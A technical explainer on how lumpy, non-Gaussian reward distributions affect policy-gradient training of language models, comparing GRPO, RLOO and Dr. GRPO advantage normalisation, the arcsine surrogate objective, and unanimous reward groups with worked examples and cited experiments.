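# Lumpy, non-Gaussian reward distributions and their effects on policy optimisation

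## How sampled rewards become a training signal

Reinforcement learning methods train a system on scores. To train a language model, a program repeatedly gives the model a prompt, samples one or more answers, obtains a number for each answer (its reward), and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The program can obtain the reward by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, running tests on code, or having a second model grade an essay.

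Sampled rewards seldom form a bell curve. A maths answer is right or wrong, and a grader limited to whole marks from 0 to 5 can give only six scores. A reward distribution is lumpy when its mass sits on a few values, or in separate clusters with little between them. Raw rewards rarely go straight into the update. The program usually subtracts an average first, and it may also divide by a measure of spread, add several scores into one, or keep only the best answer of a batch. The shape of the distribution matters because it affects the result of each operation.

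### The policy gradient

In this setting the model goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution over possible answers y to a prompt x, written π(y | x). Training should raise J, the average reward of the answers that the policy produces. A checker that compares two numbers has no slope to follow, so the program cannot improve J by differentiating the reward. It can differentiate the probability of an answer, though, and that turns out to be enough:

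∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here R(y) is the reward of answer y, E is the average over answers sampled from the policy, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. The baseline, b, is a reference value subtracted from the reward. Each update samples some answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make answers that scored above the baseline more probable and those that scored below it less probable, in proportion to the gap between reward and baseline. That gap, or a rescaled version of it, is the answer's advantage.

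The baseline b is not part of the goal, but subtracting it from the reward leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all answers sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π over sampled answers is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. This holds for any b that does not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Suppose two answers earn rewards of 10 and 11. Without a baseline, the program pushes both up by nearly the same amount, and which of them gains depends mostly on which it happened to sample more often. With b = 10.5, the pushes are −0.5 and +0.5, which reflect only the difference between the two rewards.

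The formula above treats the whole answer as one action. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a trainer could instead treat every token as a separate decision with its own advantage. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for treating the answer as one action because the reward arrives only once the answer is complete.

### Where the baseline comes from

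A good baseline is close to the expected reward for the prompt. One way to get it is to train a critic, a second model that predicts future reward from a partly written answer. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this kind of training, uses a critic. It also needs a lot of memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models loaded at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and the model that supplies rewards. The technical report *DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds that an accurate critic is hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward usually comes only at the last one.

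The alternative is to sample several answers to the same prompt and judge each against the others. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, used groups of eight.

Two ways of turning a group into advantages recur throughout the literature. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, compares each rollout with the mean of the others:

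Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

The baseline for rᵢ is computed without rᵢ, so the argument about b applies exactly and the gradient estimate stays unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

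Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ = (1/G) Σ rⱼ and σ = √( (1/G) Σ (rⱼ − μ)² )

σ is the population standard deviation, with 1/G under the root, rather than the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which uses 1/(G − 1). Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The full algorithm also limits how much one update can change a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither is part of the advantage calculation.

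GRPO's mean includes the rollout under judgement, which seems to break the rule about baselines. The breach is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the two-line proof. Write bᵢ for the mean of the other rewards. The group total is then rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, and dividing by G and subtracting from rᵢ gives

rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

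Subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant, which is 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. The main difference between the two methods is that GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant, drops this division, partly because dividing by σ gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts when rewards are pass-or-fail.

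### A worked group

If eight rollouts receive rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, the mean is 5/8 = 0.625. The squared rewards sum to 11, so the variance is 11/8 − 0.625² ≈ 0.984 and the standard deviation is about 0.99.

| Reward | Rollouts | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.625 | −0.63 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.375 | +0.38 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 1 | +2.375 | +2.39 | +2.71 |

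Dividing by σ changes almost nothing here, but only because σ happens to be close to 1. If every reward were ten times larger, the GRPO column would stay the same and the RLOO column would be ten times larger.

The single rollout with reward 3 accounts for 76 per cent of the total upward push. The two rollouts with reward 1 get a mild push up because the five zeros keep the mean below 1. If one of those zeros had been a second 3, the mean would have been exactly 1 and the rollouts with reward 1 would have received no push. If another zero had also been a 3, the program would have pushed them down. The same answer with the same score can therefore gain or lose probability depending on the other scores in its group.

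### Four lumpy shapes

The rewards in a group are a small sample from the reward distribution, which describes how often the current model gets each reward value on a given prompt. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as a generative model of rewards. When the reward function is deterministic, all the randomness in the reward comes from the policy, and each update to the policy can change the distribution.

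The simplest lumpy reward distribution has two values. For example, a maths answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The pass rate p, the probability that the current model's answer is correct, determines the whole distribution. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p).

Graded rewards take a few values instead of two. They can come from a judge model that awards whole marks or from a test suite. If the reward is the share of ten unit tests that a program passes, it can take only eleven values. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trains code models on a graded reward of this sort. Adding pass-or-fail rewards together also produces a graded reward. With two of them, say one for correctness and one for format, the total is 0, 1 or 2, as in an example in *GDPO* (2026). A total of 1 doesn't identify which reward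 the answer earned.

Some tasks have an easy, safe answer that earns a middling reward and a rare answer that earns more. Ramasubramanian and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed-up over the original, so copying the input unchanged earned 1. Before training, 74.4 per cent of rollouts were incorrect and 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, which put a tall spike at 1. Only 2.1 per cent were both correct and faster, and their rewards could take any value above 1. The distribution is therefore partly continuous but still lumpy. The group of eight in the table is a simplified example of this shape.

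Finally, rewards can fall into separate clusters because the model has several strategies for the same prompt. For example, a research assistant's reports might be graded from 0 to 100, with grades near 20 when it answers from memory and near 80 when it consults sources. The overall mean might be 50, a grade that hardly any report receives. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, study a similar case, in which agents may call a search engine any number of times before answering. They argue that answers with no searches and answers with several have different reward distributions, and that one shared baseline compares "apples-to-oranges". However, their reward was an exact match with the reference answer, so each rollout still scored 0 or 1. The clusters differ in how often they score 1, and a histogram of the rewards would show two bars that don't correspond to the strategies.

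### Within a prompt and across prompts

All four shapes describe rewards on one prompt. The distribution across the thousands of prompts in a training set can look quite different. *BNPO* (Xiao, Zhang and Cao, 2025) treats the two separately. On a single question q, the reward is 1 with probability p(q), the pass rate, and 0 otherwise. Across questions, p(q) varies, and the paper models that variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. If both of its parameters exceed 1, the curve has a single hump, even though each question still yields only zeros and ones. If both are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most questions either nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

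Pooling rewards across prompts hides how much they vary within each prompt, and the training signal depends on that variation. Suppose every prompt in one dataset has a pass rate of one half, while in another dataset half the prompts have a pass rate of 0 and the rest a pass rate of 1. The pooled rewards are half zeros and half ones in both cases. In the first dataset, a group of eight answers to the same prompt contains both right and wrong answers more than 99 per cent of the time. In the second it never does, so every reward equals its group mean and every advantage is zero. The C++ figures above also pool all the test problems, so they do not show how many individual programs had any chance of a faster rewrite.

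The training signal also depends on whether rewards are normalised within each prompt or across the batch. GRPO uses the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for a single prompt. Liu and colleagues compare this with batch-level normalisation, which uses the mean and standard deviation over all the rollouts in a training batch. Suppose a batch holds two groups of eight rollouts, one with seven correct answers and the other with one. Under GRPO, each correct answer in the first group gets +0.38, and the lone correct answer in the second gets +2.65. Under batch-level normalisation, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 because half the answers are correct, so every correct answer gets +1.

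### Where a bell curve comes in

GRPO does not assume that rewards are normally distributed, even though its formula is the z-score, which introductory statistics courses usually teach alongside the normal distribution. The argument for subtracting a baseline relies only on the fact that probabilities sum to one, so it holds for any reward distribution. Dividing by σ does not require normality either. The resulting advantages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for any group whose rewards are not all equal. There may still be other reasons to object to the division.

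The mean and standard deviation completely determine a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. They generally do not determine other distributions unless something else is known, for instance that the only possible values are 0 and 1. A Gaussian with the worked group's mean and standard deviation would put 26 per cent of rewards below zero, where the group has none, and about one rollout in 120 at 3 or more, where the group has one in eight. An advantage of +2.39 means that a reward is 2.39σ above the mean. How rare such a reward is depends on the shape of the distribution, so it need not be a one-in-120 event.

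Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected value of that score depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, which forecasts often assume is Gaussian. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) predicts the best of n samples as the mean plus σ times a factor of roughly √(2 ln n), which is the correct growth rate for normal draws. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the true rewards of answers as independent Gaussian draws, while *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that only the upper tail is Gaussian.

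## Dividing by the standard deviation when answers pass or fail

A pass-or-fail reward leaves the standard deviation little to measure. If k of the G rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The count k therefore determines every advantage in the group. Dividing by σ rescales all the advantages within a group by the same factor, but σ differs from prompt to prompt, so the division changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

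### One group of answers

A correct answer has reward 1, so its GRPO advantage is (1 − k/G)/σ. An incorrect answer gets −(k/G)/σ. Substituting for σ gives

A₊ = √((G − k)/k) for a correct answer, A₋ = −√(k/(G − k)) for an incorrect one

The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger absolute value. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is √7 ≈ +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four are correct, the correct answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If seven are correct, the one wrong answer gets −2.65.

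To form the update, the program multiplies each advantage by ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), the direction that makes answer i more probable, and averages over the group. Write s̄₊ for the mean of these directions over the correct answers and s̄₋ for the mean over the incorrect ones. The k correct answers contribute k·A₊ = √(k(G − k)) times s̄₊, and the G − k incorrect answers contribute minus the same number times s̄₋. Dividing by G gives

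GRPO update = (√(k(G − k)) / G) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋) = σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any group size and number of model parameters, as long as the rewards are 0 or 1. It applies to the first update after sampling, before GRPO's limit on probability changes takes effect, and it leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

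GRPO's update is proportional to σ even though GRPO divides by σ, because the undivided update, which Dr. GRPO uses, is σ² times the same contrast. Dividing by σ leaves one factor of σ. The numbers for groups of eight are below.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | GRPO multiplier (σ) | Dr. GRPO multiplier (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
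| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, there is no contrast and no update. Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update, which is slightly imprecise because σ multiplies the contrast, whose length can also vary between prompts. When k = 1, for instance, s̄₊ comes from a single answer and may be very noisy.

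### From one group to an objective

The identity describes a single group. To find GRPO's objective over many groups, we need the average contrast.

The pass rate p is the total probability of all the correct answers. Its gradient, ∇p, is therefore p times the average of ∇ log π over correct answers, which makes that average ∇p/p. Over all answers together the average of ∇ log π is zero, the same fact that makes baselines harmless, so the average over incorrect answers must be −∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other, the expected contrast is

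∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

Dr. GRPO multiplies the contrast by σ², which averages p(1 − p) apart from the constant (G − 1)/G. The two factors of p(1 − p) cancel and ∇p remains, so Dr. GRPO climbs the pass rate itself. GRPO multiplies by σ, which in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). That leaves

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ (2 arcsin √p)

where the last step is the chain rule, because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With large groups, then, GRPO climbs 2 arcsin √p instead of p.

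This interpretation comes from *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026). The paper treats 2 arcsin √p as a surrogate reward, which the algorithm implicitly maximises in place of the pass rate. Conversely, a designer can choose any smooth function F(p) and maximise it by multiplying GRPO's advantages by F′(p)·√(p(1 − p)), with the group's share of correct answers in place of p. Choosing F(p) = p undoes the division by σ and recovers Dr. GRPO's advantage.

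Statisticians have long used the arcsine to equalise the noise in proportions. The share of correct answers in a group of G has variance p(1 − p)/G, so it is much noisier at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.05. After the transformation 2 arcsin √p, the variance is roughly 1/G whatever p is. GRPO equalises the noise in the same way, but this changes the objective.

GRPO weights a small improvement in a prompt's pass rate, p, by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. Dr. GRPO gives every improvement a weight of 1. Only the relative weights matter, since changing the learning rate can offset a constant factor. GRPO weights an improvement on a prompt with a 5 per cent pass rate about 2.3 times as heavily as the same improvement on a prompt with a 50 per cent pass rate.

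Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt every time, so for a model that could reach that point, the weights would affect only how it got there. They matter more when training stops early or when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. Suppose an update would raise the pass rate on one prompt from 5 to 10 per cent and lower it on another from 50 to 43 per cent. The average pass rate would fall by one point, so Dr. GRPO's objective would fall. The arcsine objective would rise, because it would gain 0.19 on the first prompt and lose 0.14 on the second.

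Those weights apply only to very large groups. In a small group drawn from a hard prompt, σ is often exactly zero, and its average falls well short of √(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight produce 93 per cent of the large-group gradient at p = 0.5 but only 54 per cent at p = 0.05. The weights of 2 and 4.6 then become about 1.9 and 2.5, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2.3. As p approaches zero, the weight levels off at √(G − 1), the advantage of a lone correct answer, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. At that group size, the trade in the previous paragraph is no longer worthwhile, though only narrowly. Reaching 95 per cent of the large-group gradient takes 69 rollouts at p = 0.05, compared with 11 at p = 0.5. Any benefit or harm from the difficulty weight therefore depends heavily on group size.

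### Two uses of "difficulty bias"

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called the extra weight "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO to remove it. They argue that the gradient of average reward allows subtracting a baseline but not dividing by a standard deviation that differs between questions. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning programs commonly normalise advantages, but those programs usually do so over a whole batch, which does not change the relative weights of the questions in that batch.

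Their experiments are weaker evidence on this point than the derivation, because they do not isolate the effect of σ. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by σ and a division of each answer's loss by the number of tokens in the answer. The division by length softens the penalty per token on long wrong answers, so one would expect removing it to change answer length. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on competition maths questions with each algorithm. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, without reducing accuracy.

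Under GRPO, as under Dr. GRPO, the update is largest when a group is evenly split between correct and incorrect answers. With one correct answer out of eight, the sizes of the eight advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 when four are correct. Later descriptions sometimes overstate the bias from dividing by the standard deviation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), very easy and very hard prompts get "systematically larger advantage magnitudes" than evenly split ones. That is true of the rare answer in a lopsided group, but not of the group as a whole.

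The update is smallest at the extremes, even though the weight is largest there, because the pass rate of a very hard or very easy prompt barely responds to a change in the parameters. For a simple policy with one parameter θ and a pass rate p that is a logistic function of θ, the slope of the pass rate is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.05. Multiplying these slopes by GRPO's weights of 2 and 4.6 gives updates of 0.5 and 0.22. The harder prompt therefore gets 44 per cent of the other prompt's update under GRPO, compared with 19 per cent under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ, so the division narrows the gap without reversing it.

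Papers also define "difficulty bias" differently, so whether a method removes it depends on the definition. *DisCO* (2025), which proposes a different training objective, shows that Dr. GRPO multiplies the contrast between correct and incorrect answers by p(1 − p), and concludes that Dr. GRPO still has difficulty bias. The algebra is the same as above, but Liu, Chen and colleagues consider a method unbiased if every unit of improvement in pass rate counts equally, whereas *DisCO* requires the multiplier to be the same for every question. By *DisCO*'s standard, GRPO, with its multiplier of √(p(1 − p)), is less biased than Dr. GRPO.

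### How much of the update goes to extreme prompts

The formulas depend on p, so their practical effect depends on how pass rates are spread over a training set. Bay and Yearick worked this out for Big-Math, a collection of maths problems. Of these, 215,608 have a published solve rate, based on 64 answers per problem from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They defined extreme prompts as those with a solve rate below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and calculated what share of the total gradient would come from them under each method.

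| Setting | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme prompts, very large groups | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Middling prompts (solve rate 40–60%), very large groups | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| Extreme prompts, simulated run with groups of eight | 14.3% | 17.0% |

Dividing by σ nearly doubles the share that goes to extreme prompts when groups are very large, but increases it by less than three percentage points when groups have eight answers. Many programs sample eight answers per prompt, and for them the bias looks modest.

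Both calculations assume that the contrast between correct and incorrect answers is the same size on every prompt, but a language model's correct and incorrect answers may differ greatly on one prompt and hardly at all on another. The solve rates also come from one fixed model, whereas pass rates change during training.

The figures for groups of eight come from a simulation in which Bay and Yearick ran 150 training steps on 6,000 artificial prompts. Each prompt had its own one-parameter logistic policy, as described above, and a starting pass rate drawn from Big-Math. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

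This shows that the difficulty weight can speed up progress on hard prompts, but the experiment did not use a language model. The prompts shared no parameters, so progress on one could not affect another, and the trade-offs that distinguish the two objectives could not arise. Also, because σ is at most one half, a GRPO update is at least twice as long as the Dr. GRPO update for the same group. If both methods used the same learning rate, some of the gap between 0.99 and 0.88 would come from larger steps on every prompt rather than extra weight on hard ones.

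### Training runs with and without the division

Results from experiments on real language models are much less clear-cut. The most direct test is in *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning model. To look for the effects of difficulty bias, its developers compared three ways of normalising advantages: within each group, as GRPO does; within each minibatch, the set of answers used for a single parameter update; and not at all. They found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how fast the answers grew longer, and chose minibatch normalisation for the rest of their experiments.

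The rest of Mistral's training recipe may help explain the null result. The developers selected maths problems of a "goldilocks" difficulty by sampling 16 solutions per problem from an existing model and discarding problems that it never solved or solved too often. They then trained a stronger model on the remaining problems and used it to grade the whole collection again. Together with an earlier format check, this reduced the collection from 699,000 problems to 38,000. During training, they also dropped groups with no variation in reward. The remaining problems should include few at the extremes of difficulty, where the two objectives differ most.

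The rewards in *Magistral* were not purely 0 or 1 either. An answer in the wrong format got 0. One in the right format got 0.1, plus another 0.9 if it was correct. Keeping to the user's language could add 0.1, and excessive length could subtract up to 0.1. The derivation above therefore fits these runs only approximately.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the same three-way comparison on a model with 8 billion parameters, with 16 answers to each maths problem. All three variants performed similarly, and the team chose batch-level normalisation because it was marginally better and, in their view, theoretically sound. They then built a full training recipe and undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs were heading for about the same final pass rate, and the choices mainly affected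 how quickly the model approached it. Three repeats of the full recipe suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on that rate, so a small effect of normalisation could easily have gone undetected.

Smaller studies do report differences, but not in a consistent direction. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with groups of eight on four sciences and software tool use. They compared two runs that differed only in the division by σ. Scores are average accuracy over 16 answers per question.

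| Task | Test questions | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 210 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Physics | 80 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| Biology | 50 | 58.9 | 53.2 |
| Materials science | 94 | 69.8 | 73.3 |
| Tool use | 68 | 67.3 | 63.5 |
| Average | | 65.8 | 64.6 |

Dividing by the standard deviation scored higher on three tasks and lower on two, by several points each time, on rather small test sets. Liu, Cao and colleagues take its higher average as support for the division, but when they instead scored the majority answer out of 16, the averages were 67.3 and 67.1. It is hard to conclude from these results that either method is better.

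*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports the opposite result for one model. Its models played Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 0.85 without the division and 0.60 with it, by far the largest gap in any of these comparisons. A model twice the size reached 0.84 without it and 0.86 with it. A general flaw in the formula would presumably have hurt both models, so the smaller model's result may have more to do with the stability of that training set-up.

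*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for k from 1 to 256. Averaged over k, Dr. GRPO beat GRPO by 0.5, 0.8 and 4.2 points in three comparisons. If GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts helped a model solve problems that it almost never solves, the benefit should show at k = 256, where one success in 256 attempts is enough. The methods tied there in two of the comparisons, and Dr. GRPO led by 95.0 to 92.5 in the third. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats length, so this isn't a clean test of the division. Still, the results show no sign of the benefit that the simulation suggests.

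Developers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a training method that adds later improvements to GRPO, including leaving out the division by σ. A summary of the method, *OlmoRL / GRPO*, gives the removal of difficulty bias as the reason. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also drops the division, but for finely graded rewards, where nearly equal scores cause a separate problem. It calls the division "often reasonable" for pass-or-fail rewards.

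### Whether hard prompts deserve extra weight

One argument against the extra weight is that it changes the objective. If developers want the highest average pass rate on prompts like those in the training set, Dr. GRPO's objective is exactly that. GRPO's arcsine objective can rank a model higher even when its average pass rate is lower, as the trade between two prompts showed. Nobody chose the arcsine objective for its merits as a goal; it resulted from a formula meant to put rewards on a common scale.

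A very low pass rate can also mean that the reference answer is wrong, not that the problem is hard. A good model will then nearly always fail the check, and the occasional answer that passes will share the reference's mistake. If it is the only one in a group of eight to pass, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. To guard against this, *Magistral* discarded problems on which most sampled answers agreed with one another but not with the reference. How much this matters for the choice of divisor depends on how many such errors remain in a dataset, which none of the comparisons above measured.

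However, the average pass rate on training prompts is rarely the end goal. Developers want a model that can solve new and harder problems, and it may learn more from improving from 5 to 10 per cent on a hard prompt than from 50 to 55 per cent on a middling one. Progress from 5 per cent is also slow under Dr. GRPO because the gradient is small there. Bay and Yearick allow that dividing by the standard deviation can help rescue hard prompts, but leave open whether the extra weight improves performance beyond the range of difficulty in training.

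Liu, Cao and colleagues go further and treat the division as a benefit. They start from a known lower bound on how much a prompt can contribute to learning, which for raw rewards is proportional to the reward variance, p(1 − p). After dividing by σ, the leading term of the bound is the same for every prompt that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. This result is almost automatic, because the division gives every such prompt a reward variance of 1. The bound also now measures improvement in units of σ instead of percentage points of accuracy.

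Their experiment with a second algorithm is more persuasive. In self-distillation, the model learns from its own predictions after seeing feedback on its answers, and the basic algorithm takes no account of a question's pass rate, p. Liu, Cao and colleagues multiplied each question's loss by either √(p(1 − p)), as in GRPO, or p(1 − p), as in Dr. GRPO. Average accuracy was 74.8 per cent with √(p(1 − p)), 71.3 per cent with p(1 − p) and 71.6 per cent with no weighting. The square root did best on all five tasks. The experiment used one model and a different algorithm, so it does not settle the matter for GRPO, but it suggests that Dr. GRPO can concentrate too heavily on prompts with middling pass rates.

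The argument that hard prompts deserve more attention doesn't justify the extra weight that GRPO also gives to easy ones. GRPO's weight is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95 per cent of the time gets the same 4.6 as one that it solves 5 per cent of the time. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a simple alternative, multiplying GRPO's update by 1 − p, which favours hard prompts without also favouring those the model has nearly mastered. The weight becomes about 4.4 at p = 0.05 and 0.23 at p = 0.95, and the matching surrogate reward is arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). They note that the developers of the model Kimi k1.5 in effect did the same thing by sampling prompts more often the more the model failed on them.

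## Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the G answers produce no update. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the numerator is zero. Graded rewards have the same problem, because eight essays that all score 3 out of 5 give no more signal than eight that all score 0.

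### How often it happens

With pass-or-fail rewards, a group is unanimous if all G answers are right or all are wrong. When the program samples the answers independently, the probability is

P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The probability that all answers in a group of eight get the same reward is under 1 per cent at a pass rate of 0.5, 43 per cent at 0.1 and 92 per cent at 0.01.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the solve rates published with Big-Math. On average, 59 per cent of prompts would yield a unanimous group of four, 44 per cent a unanimous group of eight, and 17 per cent a unanimous group of 64. Drawing groups of eight from the logged answers gave 43 per cent, so the formula fits well. They also describe 11.2 per cent of the problems as unanimous at any group size, because the model that produced the solve rates failed all 64 attempts (4.0 per cent) or passed all 64 (7.2 per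 cent). That figure is probably too high. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 per cent has a 53 per cent chance of showing no success in 64 attempts, but a large enough group would almost certainly contain a success.

The average pass rate of a dataset is a poor guide to how many groups will be unanimous. The formula is convex in p, so a mix of easy and hard prompts always produces at least as many unanimous groups as a uniform set with the same average. Nie, Wu and colleagues logged 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths (*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, 2026). Applying the formula to the model's initial accuracy of about 25 per cent gives 32 per cent unanimous groups. The logged figure was 69 per cent, and in most of those groups every answer was wrong.

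The rate also changes as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, so each batch held fewer useful prompts. Outside maths, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 safety prompts in which the model learned nothing until the training set grew to 1,000. Nobody counted the unanimous groups in that run, but they are a plausible cause, since a harmful request can easily draw eight refusals that all earn full marks.

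### How many answers a prompt needs

Larger groups are less likely to have all their answers get the same reward, but the size needed to make this rare depends heavily on the pass rate. The third column of the table gives the smallest group size that produces both passing and failing answers at least 95 per cent of the time. The last two columns, from Bay and Yearick, give the size at which GRPO's average update reaches 95 or 99 per cent of its large-group value.

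| Pass rate | Unanimous groups of eight | Size for 95% mixed | Size for 95% of the gradient | Size for 99% of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 5.8% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 43% | 29 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 59 | 69 | 273 |

GRPO's update is proportional to σ, and the average σ of a finite group falls short of √(p(1 − p)) by a fraction of roughly 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). Setting that fraction equal to a tolerated shortfall ε gives Bay and Yearick's group-size law:

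G ≈ 1 / (8εp(1 − p))

At p = 0.05, the law gives 263 for a shortfall of 1 per cent, close to the exact 273. For a shortfall of 5 per cent, it gives 53 instead of the exact 69, because it underestimates how much unanimous groups add to the shortfall when they are common.

This law applies to GRPO but not to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ. Dr. GRPO's average update is (G − 1)/G times ∇p at every pass rate. With p = 0.05 and groups of eight, two thirds of the groups give no update, but the average over all groups is 7/8 of ∇p because the updates from mixed groups are large enough to make up for the zeros. For Dr. GRPO, unanimous groups waste computation and make the updates noisier, but they don't change the objective.

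### A bias in the groups that remain

Mixed groups are not a representative sample of a prompt's groups. Suppose the program draws 1,000 groups of eight answers for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1. It should get about 800 correct answers. About 430 of the groups contain no correct answers, so all 800 are in the other 570. The share of correct answers in those 570 groups is 800/4,560, or about 0.18, instead of 0.1.

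Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, turn this into a theorem. For independent pass-or-fail rewards and any p strictly between 0 and 1,

E[group mean | mixed] = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

Among mixed groups, the group mean on average overstates the pass rate p when p is below one half, equals it at one half, and understates it when p is above one half. Advantages computed from the group mean are therefore too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones, compared with reward minus p. The average error is never larger than 1/G, and for a fixed pass rate it shrinks exponentially as groups grow. With groups of eight and p = 0.3, the average baseline is 0.318, which is hardly a problem. When p is below 1/G, every mixed group has a mean above p, since one correct answer already puts the mean at 1/G.

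The errors look different once we separate right answers from wrong ones. At p = 0.1 and G = 8:

| Answer | Reward minus true pass rate | Average advantage, all groups | Average advantage, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

On a hard prompt, setting unanimous groups aside mainly affects the wrong answers, whose average penalty nearly doubles. It barely affects the correct answers, because a correct answer is in a unanimous group only if the other seven are correct too, which almost never happens. Yang and colleagues emphasise the correct answers, which receive 0.79 when they should receive 0.90. That gap comes from including each answer in its own baseline, which introduces a factor of 7/8 that is the same for every prompt and therefore harmless.

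The bias remains after dividing by σ. At p = 0.1, a correct answer's GRPO advantage averages about 2.09 in groups of eight, whereas using the true mean and standard deviation would give 3. At p = 0.5, the figures are 0.94 and 1. This shortfall depends on difficulty, so changing the learning rate can't cancel it. It is closely related to the shortfall that the group-size law describes.

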